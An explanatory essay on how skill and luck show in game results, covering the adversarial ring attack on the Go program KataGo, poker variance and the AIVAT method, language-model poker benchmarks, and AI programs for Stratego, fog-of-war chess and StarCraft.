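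| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It lost most of the games even when it searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

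The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, although a human player would see the danger in time. Capturing 50 stones changes the score by about 100 points, because one side loses about 50 points and the other gains them, so misjudging a single group can outweigh a hundred careful moves.

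The cause is still uncertain. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a suggestion from KataGo's developer that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. For example, a network might count a group's empty neighbouring points by passing a running total from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the total could come back round and include the same points twice. Self-play would rarely expose such an error because both sides would make it.

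Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Other people have used the same attack against several other leading programs.

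### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win, losing all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move.

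Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. For one, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the other, they changed the kind of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat all of these versions:

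| Repair | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with newly found attacks added, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions a move but 4% at 4,096.

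Each repaired version learned to handle the attacks in its training but not new variations, in which the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These changes hardly matter to a human defender. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause, which leaves self-play as a leading explanation. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where it needed to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move.

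Finding a new attack takes much more computing power than blocking a known one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues still conclude that the balance favours the attacker, who needs only one flaw while the defender has to find them all. But their attackers had unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed. A program that kept learning from its losses would be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence. KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to current versions.

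### When a single rating fails

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Such a loop is called non-transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors is the familiar example.

No set of Elo ratings can describe it. A 97% win rate would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. If KataGo scores 99% against an amateur, it belongs about 800 points above the amateur. The adversary should then be 1,400 points above the amateur and lose about one game in 3,000, but in fact it usually loses. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the three rating differences around the loop,

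(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0,

always cancel out and so can't all be positive. If each player beat the next equally often, the best-fitting ratings would be identical and would predict an even contest every time.

Robertie's ladder has the same problem, since it compares each player only with the one directly below. The adversary loses to people near the bottom of the ladder, yet it would stand one step above KataGo.

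Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such loops should become less important as players improve. KataGo seemed to fit this argument because it reliably beat ordinary opponents. But Go players had used it for about three years before anyone exploited the ring weakness, so its rating came from games against opponents who didn't know about it.

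## Poker: dealt cards and the number of hands needed

Chess and Go players start from equal or nearly equal positions, while poker players start each hand with whatever cards they are dealt. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards. The dealer then places five shared cards face up, three together and then two one at a time. Players bet before the shared cards appear and again after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the latest bet) or raise, and "no-limit" means a bet can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. If two or more players stay in until the end, the best five-card combination wins the pot. If everyone else folds earlier, the last player left wins it regardless of their cards.

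Hidden cards make bluffing necessary. A player who bet heavily only with excellent cards would win little, because opponents would learn to fold. Good players therefore use a mixed strategy, betting with some weak hands too, so that a bet doesn't reveal what they hold.

Two players have to put money in the pot before the betting starts. The larger of these forced bets is the big blind, and players measure their results in big blinds won per 100 hands, or bb/100. At a table with a $2 big blind, a win rate of 5 bb/100 is a profit of $10 per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gives about 5 bb/100 as the win rate of strong professionals.

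### How long an edge takes to show

Suppose a player has an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds over the same number of hands. In one block of 100 hands, the typical swing from luck is twenty times the edge. Over n blocks, the expected profit is 5n and the standard deviation is 100√n, so the chance of being ahead is Φ(0.05√n).

| Hands played | Expected profit (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance of being ahead |
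|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 94% |

At 70 hands an hour, 10,000 hands take about 140 hours, after which the better player still has a 31% chance of being behind. Playing 100,000 hands takes about 1,400 hours at one table, though online players can shorten this by playing several tables at once.

### A year of online poker

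Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, tested whether winning players keep winning. They bought records of 76.9 million hands of no-limit hold'em, played for real money from more than 600,000 accounts on a major site between October 2009 and September 2010. They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, allowing for how many hands each person had played and how much their results varied, and then looked at the next six months.

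Of the players in the top tenth who were still active, 20.7% finished in the top tenth again and 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth. Both figures would be 10% if poker were pure chance. But an individual player's earlier win rate explained only about 2% of the variation in later win rates. When the researchers pooled the players into a hundred groups by past rank, each with about a million hands in the second period, a group's earlier win rate explained 67% of the variation in later group win rates.

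They also simulated a race between the best and worst 1% of players from the first period, drawing hands at random from each group's later results. The better group was behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. It was ahead 75% of the time after 1,471 hands.

The 75% mark matters in law because many countries treat a game differently if skill outweighs chance. If skill decides a share π of contests and a coin toss decides the rest, the better player wins π + (1 − π)/2 of them, which exceeds 75% when π exceeds one half. Bewersdorff, in *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill*, argues for the same threshold and cites a 2012 ruling by a US federal court that skill predominates in poker over enough hands.

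The figure of 1,471 hands makes poker look more predictable than it is between good players, because it compares the best and worst 1% of players. Their win rates differed by 21.2 bb/100, about four times the edge in the worked example. The threshold rose to 6,512 hands for the best and worst tenths, and an edge of 5 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 100 needs about 18,000. However, the two groups mostly didn't play each other, and Potter van Loon and colleagues expect skill to show sooner when strong players face weak ones directly. Their simulation implies a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds per 100 hands for each group, so the assumed 100 is realistic.

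Being better than the other players isn't always enough to make money, because the site takes a commission from most pots. Only 32% of players finished the year ahead after commission.

### Tournaments

Tournament players pay an entry fee, receive a fixed number of chips and drop out when they run out of chips. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) studied the 2010 World Series of Poker, which had 57 tournaments and 32,496 players. Using published rankings and results from earlier years, they identified 720 players as highly skilled. These players averaged a 30.5% return on their entry fees, while everyone else averaged a 15.6% loss.

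Despite that large gap in returns, the skilled players finished ahead of the others in only 54.9% of pairings. Levitt and Miles paired every skilled player with every other player in the same tournament, leaving out pairs in which neither won a prize. Similarly, baseball teams that had reached the previous season's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not.

Such a small advantage can be so profitable because the prizes are concentrated at the top. About 90% of entrants receive nothing, and most of the others receive little. In one typical tournament, 200th place paid about $2,700 and first place $571,000. A few high finishes therefore account for much of the profit. Without the Main Event, the largest tournament, the skilled players' return falls from 30.5% to 9.8%.

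Winning one tournament is weak evidence of skill. The 311 players who had won a World Series of Poker event in an earlier year lost 14.3% of their entry fees in 2010, hardly better than the players on none of the lists. Some may have won long before and fallen behind other players since.

The rules of a tournament also affect how much skill matters. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, applied the Elo method of the Heidelberg comparison to two-player tournaments on the site PokerStars between 2014 and 2017. The table covers people who played at least 25 matches. Its third column gives the chance that a player better than 99% of the others beats one better than only 1%. The last column gives the number of matches they must play before the stronger player has more than a 75% chance of having won most of them.

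| Version and entry fee | Standard deviation of ratings | Stronger player wins a match | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, normal speed, $3.50 | 28.6 | 68.8% | 3 |
| Texas, normal speed, $3.50 | 22.9 | 66.9% | 5 |
| Omaha, fast, $3.50 | 6.7 | 55.4% | 39 |
| Texas, fast, $3.50 | 5.4 | 54.4% | 59 |
| Texas, fast, $60 | 4.8 | 54.1% | 67 |

Speed makes by far the largest difference. Players start with 75 big blinds in the normal version and 25 in the fast version, so a fast match lasts fewer hands and often ends with both players betting everything before any shared cards appear. Players in fast matches also have less time to think, and Lambrecht could not separate this effect from that of the smaller starting stacks.

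Omaha gives each player four private cards, compared with two in Texas hold'em, and the player must use exactly two of them. At the end of a hand, a player has 60 possible five-card combinations to consider, compared with 21 in Texas hold'em. This complexity may explain the wider spread of skill, though only 153 regular players contributed to the normal-speed Omaha figure. The slightly narrower spread at higher stakes probably reflects who plays there. If weak players avoid expensive games, the remaining players will be closer in skill.

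### Libratus and Pluribus

Even a program that plays better than any human must play many hands before the results show its advantage. In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's program Libratus played two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals who specialised in that game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands and 20 days. Luck alone would produce a margin that large about 0.02% of the time.

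Libratus learned an overall strategy by playing against itself in a simplified version of the game. During a match it worked out the later betting rounds in more detail, and overnight it calculated responses to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most. The goal was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an exact equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players take turns in each position. It would therefore have no weakness like the one that let amateurs beat KataGo. But the guarantee applies only to average winnings, so the strategy can still lose a session through bad luck.

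Libratus's lead swung widely during the match. It was $193,000 in chips after three days but $51,000 after six, according to Business Insider's *Humanity is making a comeback against AI in the ultimate poker showdown*. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports a lead of $459,154 at the end of the ninth day, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final margin as $1,766,250.

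Jason Les, one of the professionals, credited the recovery to studying the program's play. Luck could have contributed too. The reported significance level implies a standard deviation of about 140 big blinds per 100 hands. With that much variation and an average edge of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, Libratus would lose money in about 8% of three-day stretches, although a setback as large as this one would happen less than 2% of the time. An individual professional, playing about 1,500 hands a day, would finish ahead of Libratus on roughly one day in three.

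Pluribus, a later program by the same researchers, played six-player hold'em, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested it over 10,000 hands in 12 days. Each day it faced five of 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a separate test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

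Normally, 10,000 hands are far too few to detect an edge of 4.8. The researchers could detect it because they had a way to remove much of the luck from the results.

### Subtracting the luck

The AIVAT method compares what happened at each random event with the average of what could have happened. Suppose a poker program and its opponent have each put 100 big blinds into the pot, one card is still to come, and the program has an 80% chance of winning. Its expected result is a gain of 60 big blinds (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). If it wins 100, AIVAT subtracts 40 for good luck, and if it loses 100, AIVAT adds 160 for bad luck, so the adjusted result is a gain of 60 either way.

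Earlier in a hand nobody knows the exact chances of winning, so AIVAT uses estimates of how much each position is worth. It makes the same kind of correction for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because the program's probabilities are known. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so poor estimates don't favour either side, though they remove less of the luck.

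AIVAT also averages the result over all the hands the program might have held, giving more weight to those with which it would have been more likely to make the same bets. It can do this because the opponents can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had made those bets with a different hand.

*AIVAT* (2016) reports that the method cuts the standard deviation to about a third. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands are enough. In the worked example, 10,000 hands would identify the better player 93% of the time instead of 69%. Before this method, human-machine matches lasting several days sometimes ended without a statistically significant result (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2020).

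If AIVAT reduced the noise by the same factor for Pluribus, the standard error without it would have been about 7.5 bb/100, larger than the win rate. Brown and Sandholm could not say which professional had done best, because AIVAT requires a player's exact strategy, which nobody knows for a human.

AIVAT makes skill easier to measure, but it doesn't make the game less random. An unlucky player still loses the chips, regardless of the adjusted score.

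### Language models at the table

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to test general-purpose language models in March 2026. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that had beaten a former computer champion by 19.4 bb/100. The models received a written description of each hand and had no calculators or other tools.

| Player | Adjusted result (bb/100) | Uncertainty (±) |
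|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 15.1 |
| Folds whenever possible | −64.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 25.6 |

Every model lost, but OpenAI's best result improved from −136.2 to −16 bb/100 in less than three years, so newer models may already do better. Even after the adjustment for luck, 5,000 hands are too few to separate the top three. Without the adjustment, and with the same noise as in the Libratus match, a model that loses 16 bb/100 on average would be ahead in chips after 5,000 hands about 21% of the time.

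The benchmark probably understates how badly these models would do against an opponent who studied them. GPT-5.3 made large re-raises before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold in response. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it can't take full advantage of such habits. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every time to one who notices the pattern.

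A 2025 tournament between language models was much too short to rank the leaders. Nine models played for five days at tables with a $20 big blind, each starting with $100,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 came first with a profit of $36,691, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641. The difference is about 150 big blinds, less than a player can win or lose in one large pot. o3 won three of the five largest pots.

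TechRadar gives the length only as "thousands of hands". If each model played 4,000, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, two equally skilled models would finish more than 150 big blinds apart about 86% of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence of which model was better.

In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in total and finished first in 14 sessions, about twice as many as expected if all seven were equally skilled. Other models finished first in the remaining 36. Claude ranked only fifth for average quality of play across nine measures, such as how well it sized its bets.

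### Going broke before the edge shows

The calculations so far assume that a player can always continue after losing. Libratus and its opponents could, because both sides started every hand with a fresh stack of 200 big blinds. Someone playing with their own money may go broke partway through, which makes the loss irreversible because they can't play the remaining hands to win it back.

Let B be the player's bankroll, the total money available for play. Let μ be the edge per block of hands and σ the standard deviation per block. If the player never changes the stakes, never adds or withdraws money and keeps playing indefinitely, then

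chance of eventual ruin ≈ exp(−2μB/σ²)

The formula is exponential because a player who loses 1,000 big blinds must first lose 500 and then lose another 500. If the chance of ever losing the first 500 is 0.61, the chance of ever losing 1,000 is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37.

When results follow a normal distribution, each block multiplies the average of exp(−r × bankroll) by exp(−rμ + r²σ²/2). Setting r to 2μ/σ² makes this factor 1, so the average stays at its starting value, exp(−rB). In the long run, the player either goes broke, which makes exp(−r × bankroll) equal to 1, or builds a bankroll so large that it is close to 0. The average is then just the chance of going broke, so that chance must be exp(−rB).

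With the edge of 5 and standard deviation of 100 used earlier, a player with 500 big blinds has a 61% chance of eventually going broke. With 2,000 big blinds the chance is 14%. The same model also gives the chance of being ahead after 100,000 hands, if a player who goes broke has to stop:

| Bankroll (big blinds) | Chance of eventual ruin | Ahead after 100,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 40% |
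| 2,000 | 14% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 94% |

All three players make equally good decisions, but the one who starts with 500 big blinds is more likely to go broke than not. Players with that starting amount who go broke tend to do so early, after about 10,000 hands on average. At that point, even a player with unlimited money would have only a 69% chance of being ahead.

Potter van Loon and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their records. Players with fewer than 100 hands in the second half of the year lost an average of 79.9 bb/100, while everyone else lost 4.6. This may be because weaker players play less, but the researchers also point out that a limited budget can force someone to stop after a bad run, while a lucky player continues and later hands dilute the early success.

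A player can reduce the risk by playing for lower stakes. Halving the stakes turns a bankroll of 500 big blinds into 1,000 and cuts the chance of ruin from 61% to 37%, but it also halves the expected profit in dollars. It is hard for players to decide how cautious to be because they don't know their own edge. After 10,000 hands, the standard error of a player's win rate is still 10 bb/100, twice the edge in the example. If the true edge is zero, the formula gives a 100% chance of ruin for any bankroll.

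## Stratego and fog-of-war chess: hidden pieces without dice

Luck in poker comes from both the random cards and the fact that each player can see only some of them. The board game Stratego has hidden information but no randomness. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their own side of a 10-by-10 board, with the ranks facing away from the opponent. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the ranks, and the higher rank usually wins. However, the low-ranking Spy captures the Marshal, the highest rank, if the Spy attacks first, and a Bomb destroys any attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

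These games use no dice or shuffled cards, so all the uncertainty comes from what the opponent has chosen to hide. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements at more than 10^33. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card starting hands.

### How guessing produces luck

Suppose one of Blue's hidden pieces chases Red's Colonel, a strong piece. The chaser may be the Marshal, which beats the Colonel, or a weak Scout that Blue is using as a bluff. If Red attacks, Red gains 1 point if the piece is the Scout and loses 4 if it is the Marshal. If Red retreats, Red loses 1 point for giving up ground.

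If three chases in five are bluffs, attacking is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 on average, the same as retreating. If Blue bluffed more often, Red should always attack, and if Blue bluffed less often, Red should always retreat. Red must also be unpredictable, attacking half the time. If Red attacked less often, bluffing with a Scout would benefit Blue on average, so Blue should do it at every opportunity. A bluff loses value the more often a player uses it. One of the Stratego researchers described this difficulty to Zewe (2026) for *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

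When both sides play these mixed strategies, Red loses the Colonel in 20% of chases, captures a Scout in 30% and retreats in the other 50%. Neither player makes a mistake in any of these chases. The result depends on how their independent choices happen to match, which is as much a matter of luck as a dealt card.

Rock-paper-scissors is the limiting case. Against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, every strategy wins, on average, a third of the rounds, draws a third and loses a third. Counting a draw as half a point, even the best player has an expected score of 0.5 per round.

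### Why counting only chance moves misses the guessing

Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, worked out how much of the variation in a game's results comes from chance moves such as the deal. Their method imagines fixing every chance event in advance, for example the order of the deck, and having the same players replay the hand many times. The average result shows how far that particular deck favours one player. The total variance then splits into two parts:

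total variance = variance of these averages from deck to deck + average variance among replays of the same deck

The first part is the share due to chance. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero because the game has no chance moves, yet the result between two players who pick at random is completely unpredictable. The share remains zero even if a machine that picks at random replaces one of the players, because an opponent who also picks at random breaks even on average against any move the machine makes. Cloud and Laber conclude that their measure captures how far chance events tilt a game towards one player, not how much luck the game involves.

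They also applied the method to about 150,000 hands of two-player hold'em against a program called DeepStack. The cards typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit per hand. Cards can still matter a lot in a particular hand, because the method averages over cases where both players have bet their whole stacks and the last card can decide everything, and cases where one player has already folded and it is irrelevant. AIVAT, which allows for the bets and for the program's own random choices, removes about eight-ninths of the variance. The 0% to 2% figure may also be too low because it comes from a neural network, and any effect of the cards that the network failed to learn is attributed to other causes.

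Cloud and Laber invented a game called SkillRPS to measure skill and guessing together. In its simplest form, each player has a skill level from 1 to n and plays one round of rock-paper-scissors. The winner of the round adds a bonus to their level, and the higher total wins the game. If there are ten equally common levels and no bonus, skill decides everything. With a bonus of ten, winning the round outweighs any skill gap, and skill explains only about 10% of the variance even though the game has no chance moves. With a bonus of three, a player who is two levels better loses a third of the time, but a player who is four levels better can't lose. How much guessing limits the stronger player therefore depends on the size of the skill gap relative to what the guesses are worth.

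### DeepNash and Ataraxos

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes Google DeepMind's DeepNash as the first program to reach the level of human experts at Stratego. DeepNash learned by playing against itself, using a method that steers play towards a Nash equilibrium, and it did not search ahead during games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games (84%) against people on the website Gravon. In one game it sacrificed several pieces, including a Colonel and a Major, to find its opponent's strongest pieces. This left it well behind in material, but it estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won. In another game it chased a Colonel with a Scout. The human mistook the Scout for the Marshal, tried to ambush it with the Spy and lost the Spy.

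Sokota and colleagues give several reasons to discount the 84%. Most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it won.

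Their own program, Ataraxos, also trained by self-play. One neural network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. In games with hidden information, this kind of learning tends to cycle between strategies, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To prevent this, the researchers first pushed the program strongly towards random play and let it change quickly, then gradually reduced both the push and the size of the changes. A third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against them and shifts its move probabilities towards the options that did best. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

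In 2025 the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85%, whereas matches between top humans are usually very close. Niemeijer had three weeks to play the games and study how the program played, and he knew it would not adapt. At the World Championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

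The researchers trained another version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only 8 pieces. They tested it in four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players:

| Opponent | Ataraxos searches ahead? | Ataraxos's wins, draws, losses | Ataraxos's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | No | 29, 4, 17 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | No | 36, 2, 12 | 74% |
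| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | No | 26, 3, 21 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | Yes | 31, 5, 14 | 67% |

Against the searching versions, Niemeijer scored 15% at the full game and 33% at Barrage. Some of that gap may come from differences in the two programs' strength relative to the best humans, or from the 50 Barrage games Niemeijer had already played against a similar version. But the full game's larger size would also favor the stronger player. With 40 pieces a side, players make many guesses, and the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, while with 8 a single wrong guess can decide the game.

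### Fog-of-war chess

Fog-of-war chess has the same pieces and nearly all the same moves as ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Because a player may not notice an attack on their king, there is no checkmate, and the game ends when someone captures a king. Neither game has dice, so the main difference between them is what the players can see.

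*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays fog-of-war chess. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. It picks a few hundred at random and looks for a strategy close to equilibrium, using Stockfish to evaluate the resulting positions. It beat the top-ranked human 16–4 in a 20-game blitz match and won 97 of 100 games against people rated between 1450 and 2006.

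No human can beat the best engines at ordinary chess on equal terms, so Obscuro's four losses in 20 games are a large change. The hidden pieces probably account for some of the difference. Obscuro may also be further from perfect play than Stockfish is at ordinary chess, where programmers have refined engines for decades.

Obscuro limits its randomness by choosing among at most three moves and randomising only when its calculations suggest that this is safe. In a 1,000-game match, it scored 70% against a version without these limits. Some unpredictability is necessary in fog-of-war chess, but a program that randomises too freely plays too many inferior moves.

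### Does guessing cap the win rate?

DeepNash's results started a debate about whether any player could beat Stratego experts nearly every time. When sanxiyn (2022) posted *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why the program had not kept improving until it always beat the best humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the hidden information might make this impossible, and guessed that a reasonably strong player who took risks could beat a perfect player 10% to 20% of the time. sanxiyn, who plays Stratego, also thought experts could beat a perfect player, though novices couldn't beat experts.

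Another reader illustrated this pattern with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has a fourth option, "nothing", which loses to the other three. Suppose a novice chooses "nothing" 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other three. An opponent who always picks at random among those three wins 80% of rounds and loses 10%. Once both players avoid "nothing", further skill doesn't help against an opponent who picks at random.

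Where perfect play requires guessing, even a perfect player's win rate must stay below 100%, because a weak opponent can always guess right by luck. Zhang and Sandholm point out that in fog-of-war chess a perfect player should occasionally lose to someone who moves at random. The perfect player sometimes leaves the king open to an early queen attack, and the random player may stumble on it. Such losses are extremely rare, however. Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against a random opponent. The debate is about how low the maximum win rate is against an expert.

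A stronger program can exceed DeepNash's 84% win rate. In demonstration games at the World Championship, DeepNash won 68% in 2023 and Ataraxos won 95% in 2025. If the two programs had been equally strong and faced similar opponents, luck would have produced such a large difference in Ataraxos's favour less than 1% of the time. The opponents may have differed, but much of DeepNash's shortfall probably came from weaker play.

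Christiano's lower figure, however, is compatible with the Niemeijer match. If Niemeijer had a 10% chance of winning each game, he would win no more than one game in 20 about 39% of the time. With a 20% chance, he would do so 7% of the time. He also drew four games, so if a draw counts as half a win, he scored 15%, which is in the middle of Christiano's range. Ataraxos also isn't a perfect player, so a loss to Niemeijer can't show how often one would lose.

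A 20-game match can show which player is better, but it gives only a rough estimate of the gap. If every game with a winner had been a coin toss, Ataraxos would have done this well about once in 3,900 matches. Its expected score against Niemeijer could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 98%, a lead of about 160 to 700 Elo points. That range assumes the games were independent, which they were not really, because Niemeijer could learn from each one. Telling a true loss rate of 5% from one of 10% would take roughly 240 games. Twenty games also gave Niemeijer little chance to find a rare flaw like KataGo's weakness with rings.

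A better test of a ceiling would compare players of very different strengths. Sokota and colleagues warn that randomising can narrow the margins between Stratego players. Suppose one player scores 85% against a second, who scores 85% against a third. Under Elo's formula, the first should score 97% against the third, but randomising may keep the real figure lower.

Obscuro's results show no clear sign of this compression. Its 80% score against the top human, rated 2318, implies a rating of about 2560. At that rating, it should lose about 4% of its games to a player rated 2006 and less than 1% to a player rated 1700. It lost 3% of its games against a group rated between 1450 and 2006. Win rates can be much lower in other games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that won 74% and 64%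 of its games against the two strongest humans. Those results could mean that the program was close to a ceiling on win rates or just that it was not much better than its opponents.

Even if the ceiling is as low as Christiano guessed, a single game of Stratego is much more predictable than a hand of poker. A professional would be ahead of Libratus about a third of the time even after a full day of hands, while Niemeijer won only one game in 20 against Ataraxos. The comparison is rough because the skill gaps in the two games can't be measured on a common scale. But Stratego players start with identical pieces, so neither begins with a worse hand, and they often make hundreds of moves, which gives the better player time to recover from a bad guess.

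## StarCraft and other real-time strategy games

Real-time strategy games hide information from players, as Stratego does, but both sides act continuously and at the same time instead of taking turns. In StarCraft II, the best-known example, each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to produce more workers, construct buildings, do research and raise an army. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. A player who loses every building loses the game. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

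### Speed of execution

In StarCraft, unlike in chess, a player may know exactly what every unit should do and still lack the time to give all the orders.

Suppose two groups of ten identical units fight, and each unit has 10 hit points and does 1 point of damage a second. One player aims all ten units at one target at a time, killing an enemy unit every second. The other player is busy elsewhere, and that group spreads its fire evenly. It does 10 points of damage in the first second, 9 in the next and so on, for a total of 55. Each unit in the first group therefore takes only 5.5 points of damage, and the group wins without losing a unit.

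Speed is more like a resource than good judgement, because it lets a player carry out more decisions of the same quality. It also gives the player more time to think, as it did for the chess bots in blitz.

### Early leads grow

Workers gather the resources used to build more workers, so a small lead in the first minutes grows. If an economy doubles every three minutes, a player who starts expanding 30 seconds earlier will have an economy about 12% larger for as long as that growth lasts. At first the difference may be only one or two workers, but later it can be enough extra units to win a battle, which widens the lead again. In one game described in *JEV-Star* (2026), the program's army was worth 900 in resources after five minutes and its opponent's was worth 1,525, and the program had lost by 10:14.

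Advantages compound, which helps a better player who gets ahead stay ahead but also magnifies the effect of a lucky guess in the opening. Luck therefore averages out less over a game's thousands of actions than it would over thousands of independent decisions.

### Scouting and surprise

Players can reduce the uncertainty by scouting, or sending a unit to see what the opponent is building. A worker gathers no resources while scouting and may die, so the player gives up resources for information.

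Suppose a player must choose between a greedy opening, which builds the economy quickly, and a safe one, which builds defences first. The player's chances of winning are:

| Player's opening | Opponent builds up normally | Opponent attacks early |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60% | 20% |
| Safe | 50% | 70% |

If the opponent attacks early in one game out of five, the greedy opening wins 52% of the time and the safe one 54%. A player who always discovers the opponent's plan in time can choose the better reply and win 62%. Scouting can therefore raise the win rate by up to 8 percentage points over the safe opening, and it helps overall if the lost income lowers the win rate by less than scouting raises it. The opponent can respond by killing the scout, hiding buildings or mixing the two plans unpredictably.

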